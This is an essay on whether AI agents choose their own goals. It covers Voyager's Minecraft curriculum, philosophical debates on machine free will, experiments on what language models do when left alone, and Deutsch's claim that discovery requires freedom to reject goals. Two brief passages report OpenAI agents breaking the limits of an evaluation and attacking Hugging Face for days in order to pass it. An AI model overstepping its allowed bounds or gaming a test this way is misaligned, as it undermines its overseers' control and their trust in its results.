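Voyager, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft, kept proposing new tasks for itself, unlike the paperclip maximiser, which never needs a new goal because it can always make another paperclip. Minecraft has no fixed storyline or set ending. Players roam a large landscape of blocks, gather wood, stone and ore, and make tools that let them dig out harder materials. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected the game to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, and let the system explore without human help.

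### How Voyager worked

Voyager worked in a loop. First, GPT-4 proposed a task, such as mining some iron ore, based on the player's equipment, its surroundings, and the tasks it had already completed or failed. Wang and colleagues call this component the automatic curriculum. A separate call to GPT-4 then wrote a short program to carry out the task. Voyager ran the program and returned any errors to GPT-4, along with feedback from the game, such as a message that the player needed two more planks. Another call to GPT-4 judged whether the player had completed the task and, if not, suggested what to change. After four failed attempts, Voyager moved on to another task.

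When a program worked, Voyager saved it in a skill library under a description of what it did. Later programs could build on it, so a program for fighting zombies might help with fighting spiders. GPT-4 itself did not change, so everything Voyager learned was in the library and the lists of tasks.

The curriculum followed a standing instruction from Wang and colleagues. The main aim was "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and the instruction also mentioned becoming the best Minecraft player in the world. Tasks had to be novel, interesting, not too hard and simple in form, such as mining, crafting or cooking something. Voyager received the game as text and could not see the screen, so the instruction ruled out building, planting and other tasks that the critic could not check. It also ruled out digging a shelter at night, because the player was supposed to keep exploring.

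This assignment is open-ended in all three ways described earlier. "As many as possible" sets no target, GPT-4 has to judge what is interesting, and finishing one task leads to a request for the next.

### What the curriculum contributed

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three earlier methods for getting language models to act. Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods, and travelled 2.3 times as far. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool. The table gives the average number of rounds AutoGPT and Voyager needed to reach each level of tool.

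| Tool | AutoGPT | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 21 |
| Diamond | never | 102, in one run out of three |

The comparison somewhat overstates Voyager's advantage, because the other methods were originally for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. Each figure also comes from at most three runs. Their experiments on Voyager's own components are more informative. When they replaced the curriculum with a random one, the number of items fell by 93 per cent, which would leave about four of the 63, because many tasks are impossible until the player has done others. A hand-designed curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, partly because it could not adapt to the player's situation. A player who starts in a desert, for example, should collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. Removing the critic, which checks whether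 a task is finished, cut the number of items by 73 per cent.

All these experiments measured success by how many new items the player found. The results therefore show that an agent with a very broad goal needs to choose its subgoals well, but not that it would have done better if it had also chosen the broad goal.

Voyager could also work on goals that came from people. Wang and colleagues moved Voyager to a new world with an empty inventory and assigned it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It completed all four in every run, using programs it had written for its own tasks. In another demonstration, people replaced the curriculum by dividing the building of a house into steps, which the rest of the system carried out.

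### Martela's functional free will

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argues that Voyager has a kind of free will. His 2025 article in *AI and Ethics* uses Voyager and a fictional assassin drone called Spitenik as examples. In the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he says that the only viable way to explain either one's behaviour is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. These are List's three conditions. According to *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an announcement from Martela's own university, Aalto, he thinks the conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

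Martela calls this functional free will because his test, like List's, is whether we need these assumptions to explain what a system does. He contrasts it with physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He does not claim that Voyager has physical free will or is conscious.

List mostly agrees with the approach but objects to the word "functional", because it may suggest a lesser form of free will than the "physical" kind. On his account, there is no physical kind, since free will exists only at the level of agents. He would just call it free will, and unlike Martela he leaves open whether any current system has it. If Voyager meets the three conditions, then on List's view it has the same capacity that people have, though perhaps much less of it.

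Voyager meets the conditions fairly well. When the task changes from mining to cooking, the program changes with it, which suggests that the task controls what Voyager does. The curriculum also chooses among many possible tasks. Wang and colleagues set the curriculum's "temperature", which governs how much chance enters a language model's choice of words, to 0.1 to encourage variety, and to 0 for the other components. Whether Voyager has alternatives in List's sense depends on whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats the tasks as options. The small amount of chance doesn't give Voyager such alternatives, just as chance doesn't give them to a roulette wheel.

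The standing instruction to upgrade its tools partly explains why Voyager makes a better pickaxe, but it doesn't specify what to do when the player has four pieces of raw iron, some coal and a furnace. GPT-4 has to select a task that serves the aim in that situation, and describing Voyager as pursuing a goal captures this well. Martela's case is therefore stronger for Voyager than for the chess computer, whose scoring rule explains most of what it does. "Only viable" is still too strong, because researchers might one day find a simpler explanation of how GPT-4 selects tasks.

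Spitenik is a fictional drone, so its behaviour is whatever Martela says it is, and it can't provide independent evidence that we need to ascribe goals to real drones. It is more useful for thinking about responsibility. Martela considers free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and he says in Aalto's announcement that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI. He is more cautious in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, where he says that if a dog attacks a child, people blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. Likewise, he thinks people could blame a drone while its developer keeps the main responsibility. A drone's developer may bear even more responsibility than a dog's owner, because the developer designed the drone.

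### Voyager's tasks and its instruction

Voyager chose its tasks but not the instruction behind them, which was to accomplish as many different things as possible. When it chose to chop wood to make planks, it was choosing only a means, as the laboratory's system did when it decided to buy a reagent. Fighting a zombie for the first time was more than a means, because beating a zombie is one of the accomplishments as well as a step toward others. Someone who wants an enjoyable holiday and decides to go sailing makes a similar choice, since sailing is part of the holiday and not just a way of getting one.

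Voyager therefore partly determined what its goal amounted to. But Wang and colleagues had already made many of the important decisions by writing an instruction that recommended rare resources and better materials and excluded whole kinds of activity. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a successor that can use images, notes that the curriculum's prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. A human player who got tired of mining might start building instead, but Voyager's curriculum was not allowed to suggest building even a hut.

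The instruction's wording also makes it harder to say which part of the system had the goal. GPT-4 is told to mentor a player, and the player is the one who speaks of "my ultimate goal". The curriculum recommends tasks for that goal, another component writes the programs, and the critic checks the results. Like the laboratory that combined a predictor with a robot, the whole system can pursue an aim even if no single component does.

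If GPT-4 had written in its reasoning, after 63 items, that the player had discovered enough, the program would still have prompted it for another task, because the main loop had no step for reconsidering the instruction and no way to finish. A few lines of code thus supplied the initiative that patients with auto-activation deficit lack, but they also removed the option to stop, which most people have.

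### Choosing goals by learning progress

Voyager's curriculum relied on GPT-4's general knowledge of Minecraft to guess which task would suit the player. A learner without that knowledge can use its own results. One method is to choose goals by learning progress, which is how much the learner's success rate on a task has improved recently:

share of practice for task i = gain on task i ÷ total gain on all tasks

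Suppose a learner has practised three Minecraft tasks. The table shows its chance of success at each one before and after practice, and how it would divide its next round among them.

| Task | Before | After | Gain | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop wood | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Smelt iron | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 95% |
| Mine a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The total gain is 0.21, so smelting iron gets 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or about 95 per cent. The learner spends little time on what it can already do and none on what seems hopeless. This would have helped Voyager's curriculum, which occasionally set the task of getting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. The rule also avoids a problem with rewarding surprise. Static on a television screen is always surprising, but watching more of it does not make anyone better at predicting it.

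However, a gain of zero can mean either that a task is impossible or that the learner is not ready for it yet. If the learner never practises getting diamonds, it will never find out which. Designers therefore usually reserve some practice for tasks chosen at random. If the Minecraft learner divided 30 per cent of its practice equally among the tasks and used learning progress to divide the rest, the shares would be about 13, 77 and 10 per cent. Cédric Colas and colleagues reserved some practice for random tasks in *CURIOUS* (2019), a system that learned to control a simulated robot arm. *CURIOUS* also counts a fall in success as a reason to practise, so it goes back to skills it is losing.

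Now suppose the learner becomes good at smelting and makes an iron pickaxe, which lets it reach diamonds. Its success at mining them rises from 0 to 0.08, while its success at each of the other tasks rises by only 0.01. By the simple formula, diamonds now get 80 per cent of the practice. An observer might say the learner has lost interest in iron and taken up diamonds, and nobody told it to switch.

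The learner does set its own next goal, but it never considers whether a skill is worth having. It would stack dirt if that were the skill it was improving at fastest. A girl learning the piano may also enjoy pieces that she is improving at, but she can have reasons to practise that don't depend on her rate of progress. She can keep working on a piece that is going badly because she wants to play it at her sister's wedding.

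### Autotelic agents

Choosing tasks by learning progress stops working if the learner masters every task on a fixed list, because no task then offers any further gain. An earlier Minecraft system by Kanitscheider and colleagues had a related limitation. According to Wang and colleagues, it chose its objectives by success rate, but only from items that people had selected.

Some researchers try to build agents that can add to the list themselves. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Colas and colleagues survey agents that learn to represent, generate, choose and pursue their own goals. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In this research, a goal has two parts, a description and a way of checking whether the agent has achieved it. For a robot arm, the description might be a position for a block, and the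 check might be whether the block is within a few centimetres of that position.

Voyager roughly fits this pattern, since its curriculum writes a short task description and its critic checks the result. The critic occasionally made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. An agent that sets its own goals depends heavily on this kind of check, because nobody else judges whether it has succeeded.

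An autotelic agent's designers still decide the criterion, such as learning progress, by which it favours one goal over another. Even so, learning need not be the agent's only final goal, with every other goal a subgoal. A woman may start learning Portuguese because she is curious, but her aim is to speak Portuguese rather than to satisfy her curiosity. In the same way, a rule about learning progress could give an agent new goals that it then pursues for their own sake. The agent would have several final goals over its lifetime, but it would not have picked any of them by judging that they were worthwhile.

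By 2026, agents could work for much longer than those of Voyager's generation, but people still usually assigned their tasks. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, write that current agents depend on outside instructions and cannot maintain and pursue goals on their own over extended interactions. The claim about outside instructions seems right in general. The claim about maintaining goals is harder to accept without qualification after OpenAI's agents persisted for days in their attack on Hugging Face, although they were working within an evaluation that people had set up.

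*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the term "free agents" for AI systems that pursue goals and interests without a defined role or explicit instructions. It concludes that no true free agents exist, because people control all current AI systems and design them for human purposes. That reason isn't decisive by itself, since a prisoner is also under other people's control and may still have goals of his own. But the conclusion is plausible for Voyager, which had a role and explicit instructions.

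### What language models do without a task

Researchers can look for goals that a system already has by giving it no task. Szeider (2025) did this with six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* Each model completed three runs of ten cycles. The prompt said, "You have no external task and can do what you want." At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the program immediately started it again with that note and its earlier messages. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, who replied only when messaged. It could not run code or do anything in the outside world.

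Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it designed experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
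| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 started a project nobody had asked for, based on the behaviour of ants. Real ants leave chemical trails that attract other ants, and programmers have copied the idea to find good routes through networks. o3 proposed adding a "negative pheromone" that would warn others away from bad routes. It then worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea and planned an experiment. Because it couldn't run the program, it traced the code step by step and found four bugs.

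One of the Gemini agents tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle. It expected to send the operator a message about complex systems, but it read its stored description of itself instead. It concluded that it could not predict its exact actions and decided to predict only their type.

The agents had somewhat more direction than the experiment's title suggests. The prompt described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have gone against it. The operator also influenced some runs. The Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that it was there for unguided exploration. A Claude Opus agent asked the operator what would count as winning in their exchange, and the operator answered, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal." The agent then began writing about how an ending can give things meaning.

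The consistency of some models is striking, but three runs are very few. Szeider also set every model's temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at 0 and still produced a different pattern each time. But a higher temperature might have revealed more variety in the models that seemed to have only one interest.

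No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's argument that many final goals would lead to self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, because the runs were short, the agents had few tools, and it is unclear whether they had any lasting goal that more resources would have helped them achieve.

Anthropic observed an even stronger tendency when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with only minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". According to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety and behaviour, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of these interactions. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations Anthropic analysed, an average of about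 96 times in each. Many conversations moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes and ended in emoji or near silence. Even in tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13 per cent of interactions reached this state within 50 turns.

The design probably made the tendency stronger. Two copies of a model have the same leanings, and each responds to what the other just wrote, with no third party to change the subject. Szeider's agents also kept reading their own earlier messages, so a slight preference for philosophy at the start could in either case grow until it dominated the conversation.

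### Choice or habit?

Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training and not genuine self-awareness. The results fit this explanation well. For GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, knowing which model was running was enough to predict the general pattern before the first cycle. If the agents had been weighing many possible projects, we might expect their choices to depend on what they discovered along the way. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Claude to have these conversations, but training can produce habits that nobody intended.

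As with Ernie, an outside cause for a preference does not show that the agent failed to choose. What the agent could do about the preference matters more. For example, a retired engineer who repairs clocks because his father did could compare that hobby with learning Portuguese, notice that he no longer enjoys repairing clocks, or stop after a friend points out that his eyesight is failing.

Szeider's runs show slight signs of this. When the operator questioned a link that the Claude Opus agent had drawn between its own nature and a theorem in logic, the agent admitted that it tended to prefer attractive connections to rigorous ones, then turned to scientific theories of consciousness. The agent changed its approach in response to a reason, though it may simply have been deferring to the operator, and it kept writing about itself.

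Asking the agents why they chose their projects would not settle the question. In another part of the study, Szeider gave each model the record of a run and had it rate its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (a rich human-like consciousness). Some of the records came from other models, but each model treated the record it received as its own history. Grok gave itself an average of 1.0 with records from its own runs and 9.3 with records from Claude Sonnet. Although the ratings concern experience rather than choice, they show how easily a model's description of itself can change with the text it is given.

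A better experiment would vary the reasons an agent has for choosing a project. Researchers could tell it that someone has already solved its problem, or that a different project would help more people, and see whether it switches. They could also give it a bad reason of the same length, to check that it isn't just following the latest suggestion. And they could replace "continuous exploration" in the prompt with a sentence that allowed the agent to stop. If the agent compared projects, changed course for good reasons and ignored bad ones, however the prompt was worded, researchers would have a fair case that it was choosing its goals. On the present evidence, "habit" better describes what most of these agents did, though some of the habits led to quite original work.

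## Research agents, and Deutsch's claim that discovery needs the freedom to reject goals

Left alone, o3 came up with the idea of a "negative pheromone" and planned an experiment to test it, though it may only have been following a habit from its training. The physicist David Deutsch thinks real discovery takes more than this. In his view, a mind that can create new explanations must also be able to reject any goal it is given. If he is right, only a system that could refuse the instruction "make discoveries" can properly carry it out.

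### A search that revises its own objective

In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch argued that nobody can specify what sets human brains apart in the way that programmers specify everything else a program does. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means a machine that thinks as people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

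1. A general intelligence creates new explanations.
2. Nobody can specify in advance what a good new explanation will be, so no fixed test can define success.
3. The objectives of the search are ideas too, and the thinker creates and improves them along the way.
4. A program that cannot reject its assigned goal cannot improve that goal or follow ideas that conflict with it.
5. Therefore, a general intelligence must be able to reject its assigned goals.

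Deutsch takes the first premise from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Updating the probabilities of existing theories is not enough, because it can't produce a new theory.

Deutsch mainly contrasts AGI with chess programs. He says that every improvement in these programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from more tightly restricting the moves they consider to those likely to lead to a win or, failing that, a draw. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent another game. A chess program can't have such ideas, and Deutsch thinks this inability is what makes it good at chess.

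Deutsch writes of an "element of free will" here, but the program could be completely deterministic. He cares that it chooses its ideas by its own methods, criteria and objectives, and that nobody can prove, without running it, what it will never think. He therefore requires less than a libertarian but more than List, whose coastal drone could have free will even if it couldn't choose a different assignment.

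Deutsch supports the argument with a story about prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, he says, people could innovate but hardly did, because their cultures trained children to dread anything new. He concludes that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. If so, a paperclip maximiser would be bad at making paperclips, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. But the story is speculative, and cultures like these would have suppressed new methods as well as new goals. Even if Deutsch is right about them, we can't tell whether people hardly innovated because new goals were suppressed or because new methods were.

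### Kepler's ellipse and the missing ether

The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weakest part of the argument. Astronomers since antiquity had assumed that planets move in circles or combinations of circles, and Johannes Kepler spent years trying to describe the path of Mars that way before he settled on an ellipse. He changed what counted as an acceptable answer, as Deutsch says discoverers do. But he kept the goal of finding out how Mars moved, and he could have given up on circles even if he had been unable to abandon that goal.

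Deutsch could point to cases in which researchers were asking the wrong question. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, but physics eventually dropped the idea of the ether. A machine with the fixed goal of measuring that motion would have kept building better instruments, when it needed to abandon that goal to discover that physics could do without the ether.

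A machine with the goal of understanding light could have dropped the ether without abandoning its goal. The broader a fixed goal is, the less it restricts discovery, and "make discoveries" is about as broad as a goal can be. Deutsch might say that even this goal could turn out to be bad, and that a person should be free to take up gardening instead. That may be an excellent reason to give an AGI the same freedom. He thinks that building one that could not help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who could not choose her own path. But this is an argument about what we would owe the machine, and it doesn't show that a machine without this freedom would discover less.

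The philosopher Peter Wolfendale distinguishes between many of the ideas that Deutsch links. In an Aeon essay on whether people could build artificial souls, he complains that debates about human-like machines conflate intelligence, consciousness and personhood. He says today's AI researchers define intelligence simply as the capacity to solve problems. He thinks a soul would combine wisdom, creativity and autonomy, and he follows Kant and Hegel in holding that freedom is what makes human beings unique. He hopes we might learn how to recreate freedom in machines by analysing its parts.

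On Wolfendale's scheme, a machine that solved problems superbly but could not, in Kant's phrase, give itself its own law would lack autonomy but be no less intelligent. Giving capacities different names does not prove that they can exist apart, and Deutsch could still insist that creativity requires autonomy. Wolfendale also describes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's idea that people can tell what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs. If Dreyfus was right, a research agent might have poor judgement because it lacks needs rather than freedom.

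### Open-endedness without a will

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, cite Deutsch's earlier work when they say that a superhuman AI will have to create, refute and refine its own explanations. Yet their definition of open-endedness does not mention a will, or even a goal. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces, which they call artifacts, are both novel and learnable:

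novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnable: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T

Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E is the expected value. Suppose a mathematician reads a system's papers in order. After ten papers, her error is 0.4 for the eleventh and 0.7 for the twentieth. The papers are novel if there is always a later one that she would find harder to predict. They are learnable if reading more of them always lowers her error on later papers, as when reading five more cuts her error on the twentieth from 0.7 to 0.5.

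Novelty and learnability are both needed to exclude junk. Static on a television is learnable, but it stops being novel once the viewer has learned that it is uniformly random. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated channels, the viewer may keep being surprised, but nothing she has seen helps her predict what comes next.

By this definition, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was open-ended. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people improved by studying its play, although its goal of winning never changed. Deutsch could answer that it only ever played Go. Hughes and colleagues agree that this kind of training cannot by itself discover new science.

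Another of their examples, a system called POET, gives Deutsch more support. POET trains many simulated agents, each in its own changing terrain, and occasionally moves an agent to a different one. Agents trained this way eventually coped with terrains that direct training could not prepare them for. Training directly for an objective can therefore be a poor way to reach it, which is close to what Deutsch says about narrow goals. But POET changed the terrains and moved the agents by a fixed procedure, and no agent had to reject any goal.

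Under this definition, what counts as interesting depends on which features the observer tries to predict, so a system can be open-ended even if other people decide what is worth learning.

### Two problems out of 68

The first question about a research agent is whether it can solve an open problem that someone else has set. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the hundreds of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 unsolved ones that he considered significant and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models did on them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A solution counted only if the model wrote a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

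GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none. Astra raised its total to five in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, but these brought the bill to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

The Lean requirement makes these scores look worse than the mathematics alone would. When an earlier OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. The scores also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of these problems solved by anyone had reached 17 by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release.

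### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made that release, of 722 manuscripts mostly produced by an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, a success rate of around 9 per cent. OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve.

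Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Hindustan Times counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a later figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs without Lean code will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

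Even Lean code guarantees only the statement it formalises. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. A cautious conclusion is that machines have solved many open problems, but nobody yet knows how many.

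These results cast doubt on Deutsch's second premise. People could specify what would count as a proof without knowing one in advance, because a checker can accept or reject each attempt. He could reply that a proof need not be an explanation, in which case the results resemble those in chess. But he has said, in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III*, that mathematics differs from other fields in its subject matter and not in how people find out about it. On that view, a mathematical discovery starts with a conjecture, as in physics, which makes it harder to dismiss hundreds of such discoveries as clever searching.

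The papers' poor writing gives him a better reply. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin. An answer that experts can't follow may be true without explaining anything to them. It also fails Hughes and colleagues' test of learnability, since reading it doesn't help a human observer predict the next answer. This may change as mathematicians work through the papers, and some already find the collection exciting.

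### Who chose the questions?

Choosing a problem is a different task from solving one, and in most of these cases people chose the problems. Bloom picked the 68 Erdős problems. OpenAI's own team compiled its sets of unsolved problems, according to the Czech television report *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* from ČT24. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI used its model on the most famous problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI's wish to keep up with a competitor therefore helped determine which problems the model worked on.

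There may be exceptions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model poses problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, this ability would be impressive without necessarily being a new kind of freedom. Voyager also proposed its own tasks, but under an instruction it could not change. A model that varies known problems until it finds one it can solve would be doing something similar.

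OpenAI describes its internal research in much the same way. In *Research acceleration*, a statement from September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. "People still set our research priorities," it added. This division of work doesn't show what the system could do if it were allowed to set the priorities, because a company might keep that decision for itself even if its system had excellent judgement.

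### When the original authors said no

The experiment most relevant to Deutsch's claim is very small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 open research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work, and knew what they had hoped to find out, rejected both results.

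No proof checker could have decided these cases. An agent working on such a question has to judge whether an experiment bears on it, whether the finding is worth having, and sometimes whether the question needs to change. The agents could write and run the code but could not make these judgments well. Two case studies are too few to say much about agents in general, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the result fits a pattern in which machines do best where people can state the test in advance.

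None of these cases provides good evidence that an agent went further and changed what counts as success, as Kepler did when he replaced the standard he had inherited with a better one. Disobedience, which Deutsch hopes for in a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", would not be enough on its own. OpenAI's agents broke the limits of their evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, but apparently they did so to understand how to pass it, which means they disobeyed rules about how to reach the goal without changing the goal itself.

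### Freedom or practice?

Deutsch would probably say that he expected this evidence. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI among the points of one of his talks. He could say that the mathematical results came from search toward a fixed test, as in chess, and that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed as soon as they had no such test to guide them.

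This reply could fit almost any result. If a system with an assigned goal succeeds, a defender can say that the task had a fixed test, and if it fails, that it lacked the freedom it needed. Deutsch doesn't offer a test for AGI that would settle the question, since he thinks that training a program to meet testable objectives is the wrong way to create one. His claim that a narrow goal makes a mind worse at unforeseen difficulties is the easiest to check. A serious Erdős problem presents many such difficulties, and a model that could not switch to another problem overcame them at least twice within a fixed budget.

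A rival explanation is that research judgement is a skill that AI systems have had less chance to practise. Software can check a model's proof within minutes, so developers can train the model on thousands of attempts. It may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and experts often disagree even then. Doctoral students face the same problem. They usually begin with a question from their supervisor and learn what is worth doing by watching which projects prove fruitful. If their early projects are dull, inexperience seems a better explanation than a lack of free will.

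Hughes and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They argue that models trained on huge amounts of human writing absorb human notions of what is interesting, and that designers can use these notions to steer an exploring agent. They also think a model can learn only so much about what is interesting from text, because people seldom record the false starts and changes of aim behind an idea. They expect a system will have to learn from its own experience of proposing ideas and seeing what results. They warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might spend its effort on obscure theorems. That would be a failure of judgement, and the ability to reject its goal would not fix it.

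I would put more weight on practice than on freedom, though the present evidence is compatible with both.

If judgement is a skill, better feedback should make agents steadily better at choosing questions that researchers later find worthwhile, even with the same assigned aims. If Deutsch is right, they should stop improving where a problem calls for a new standard of success.

Researchers could test this by giving an agent a flawed standard. Suppose they ask it to design better batteries and score each design by the energy it stores, but the highest-scoring designs tend to catch fire. A good research agent would report the fires and propose a different measure rather than keep raising the score. It would then have changed what counted as success while still doing what it was asked.
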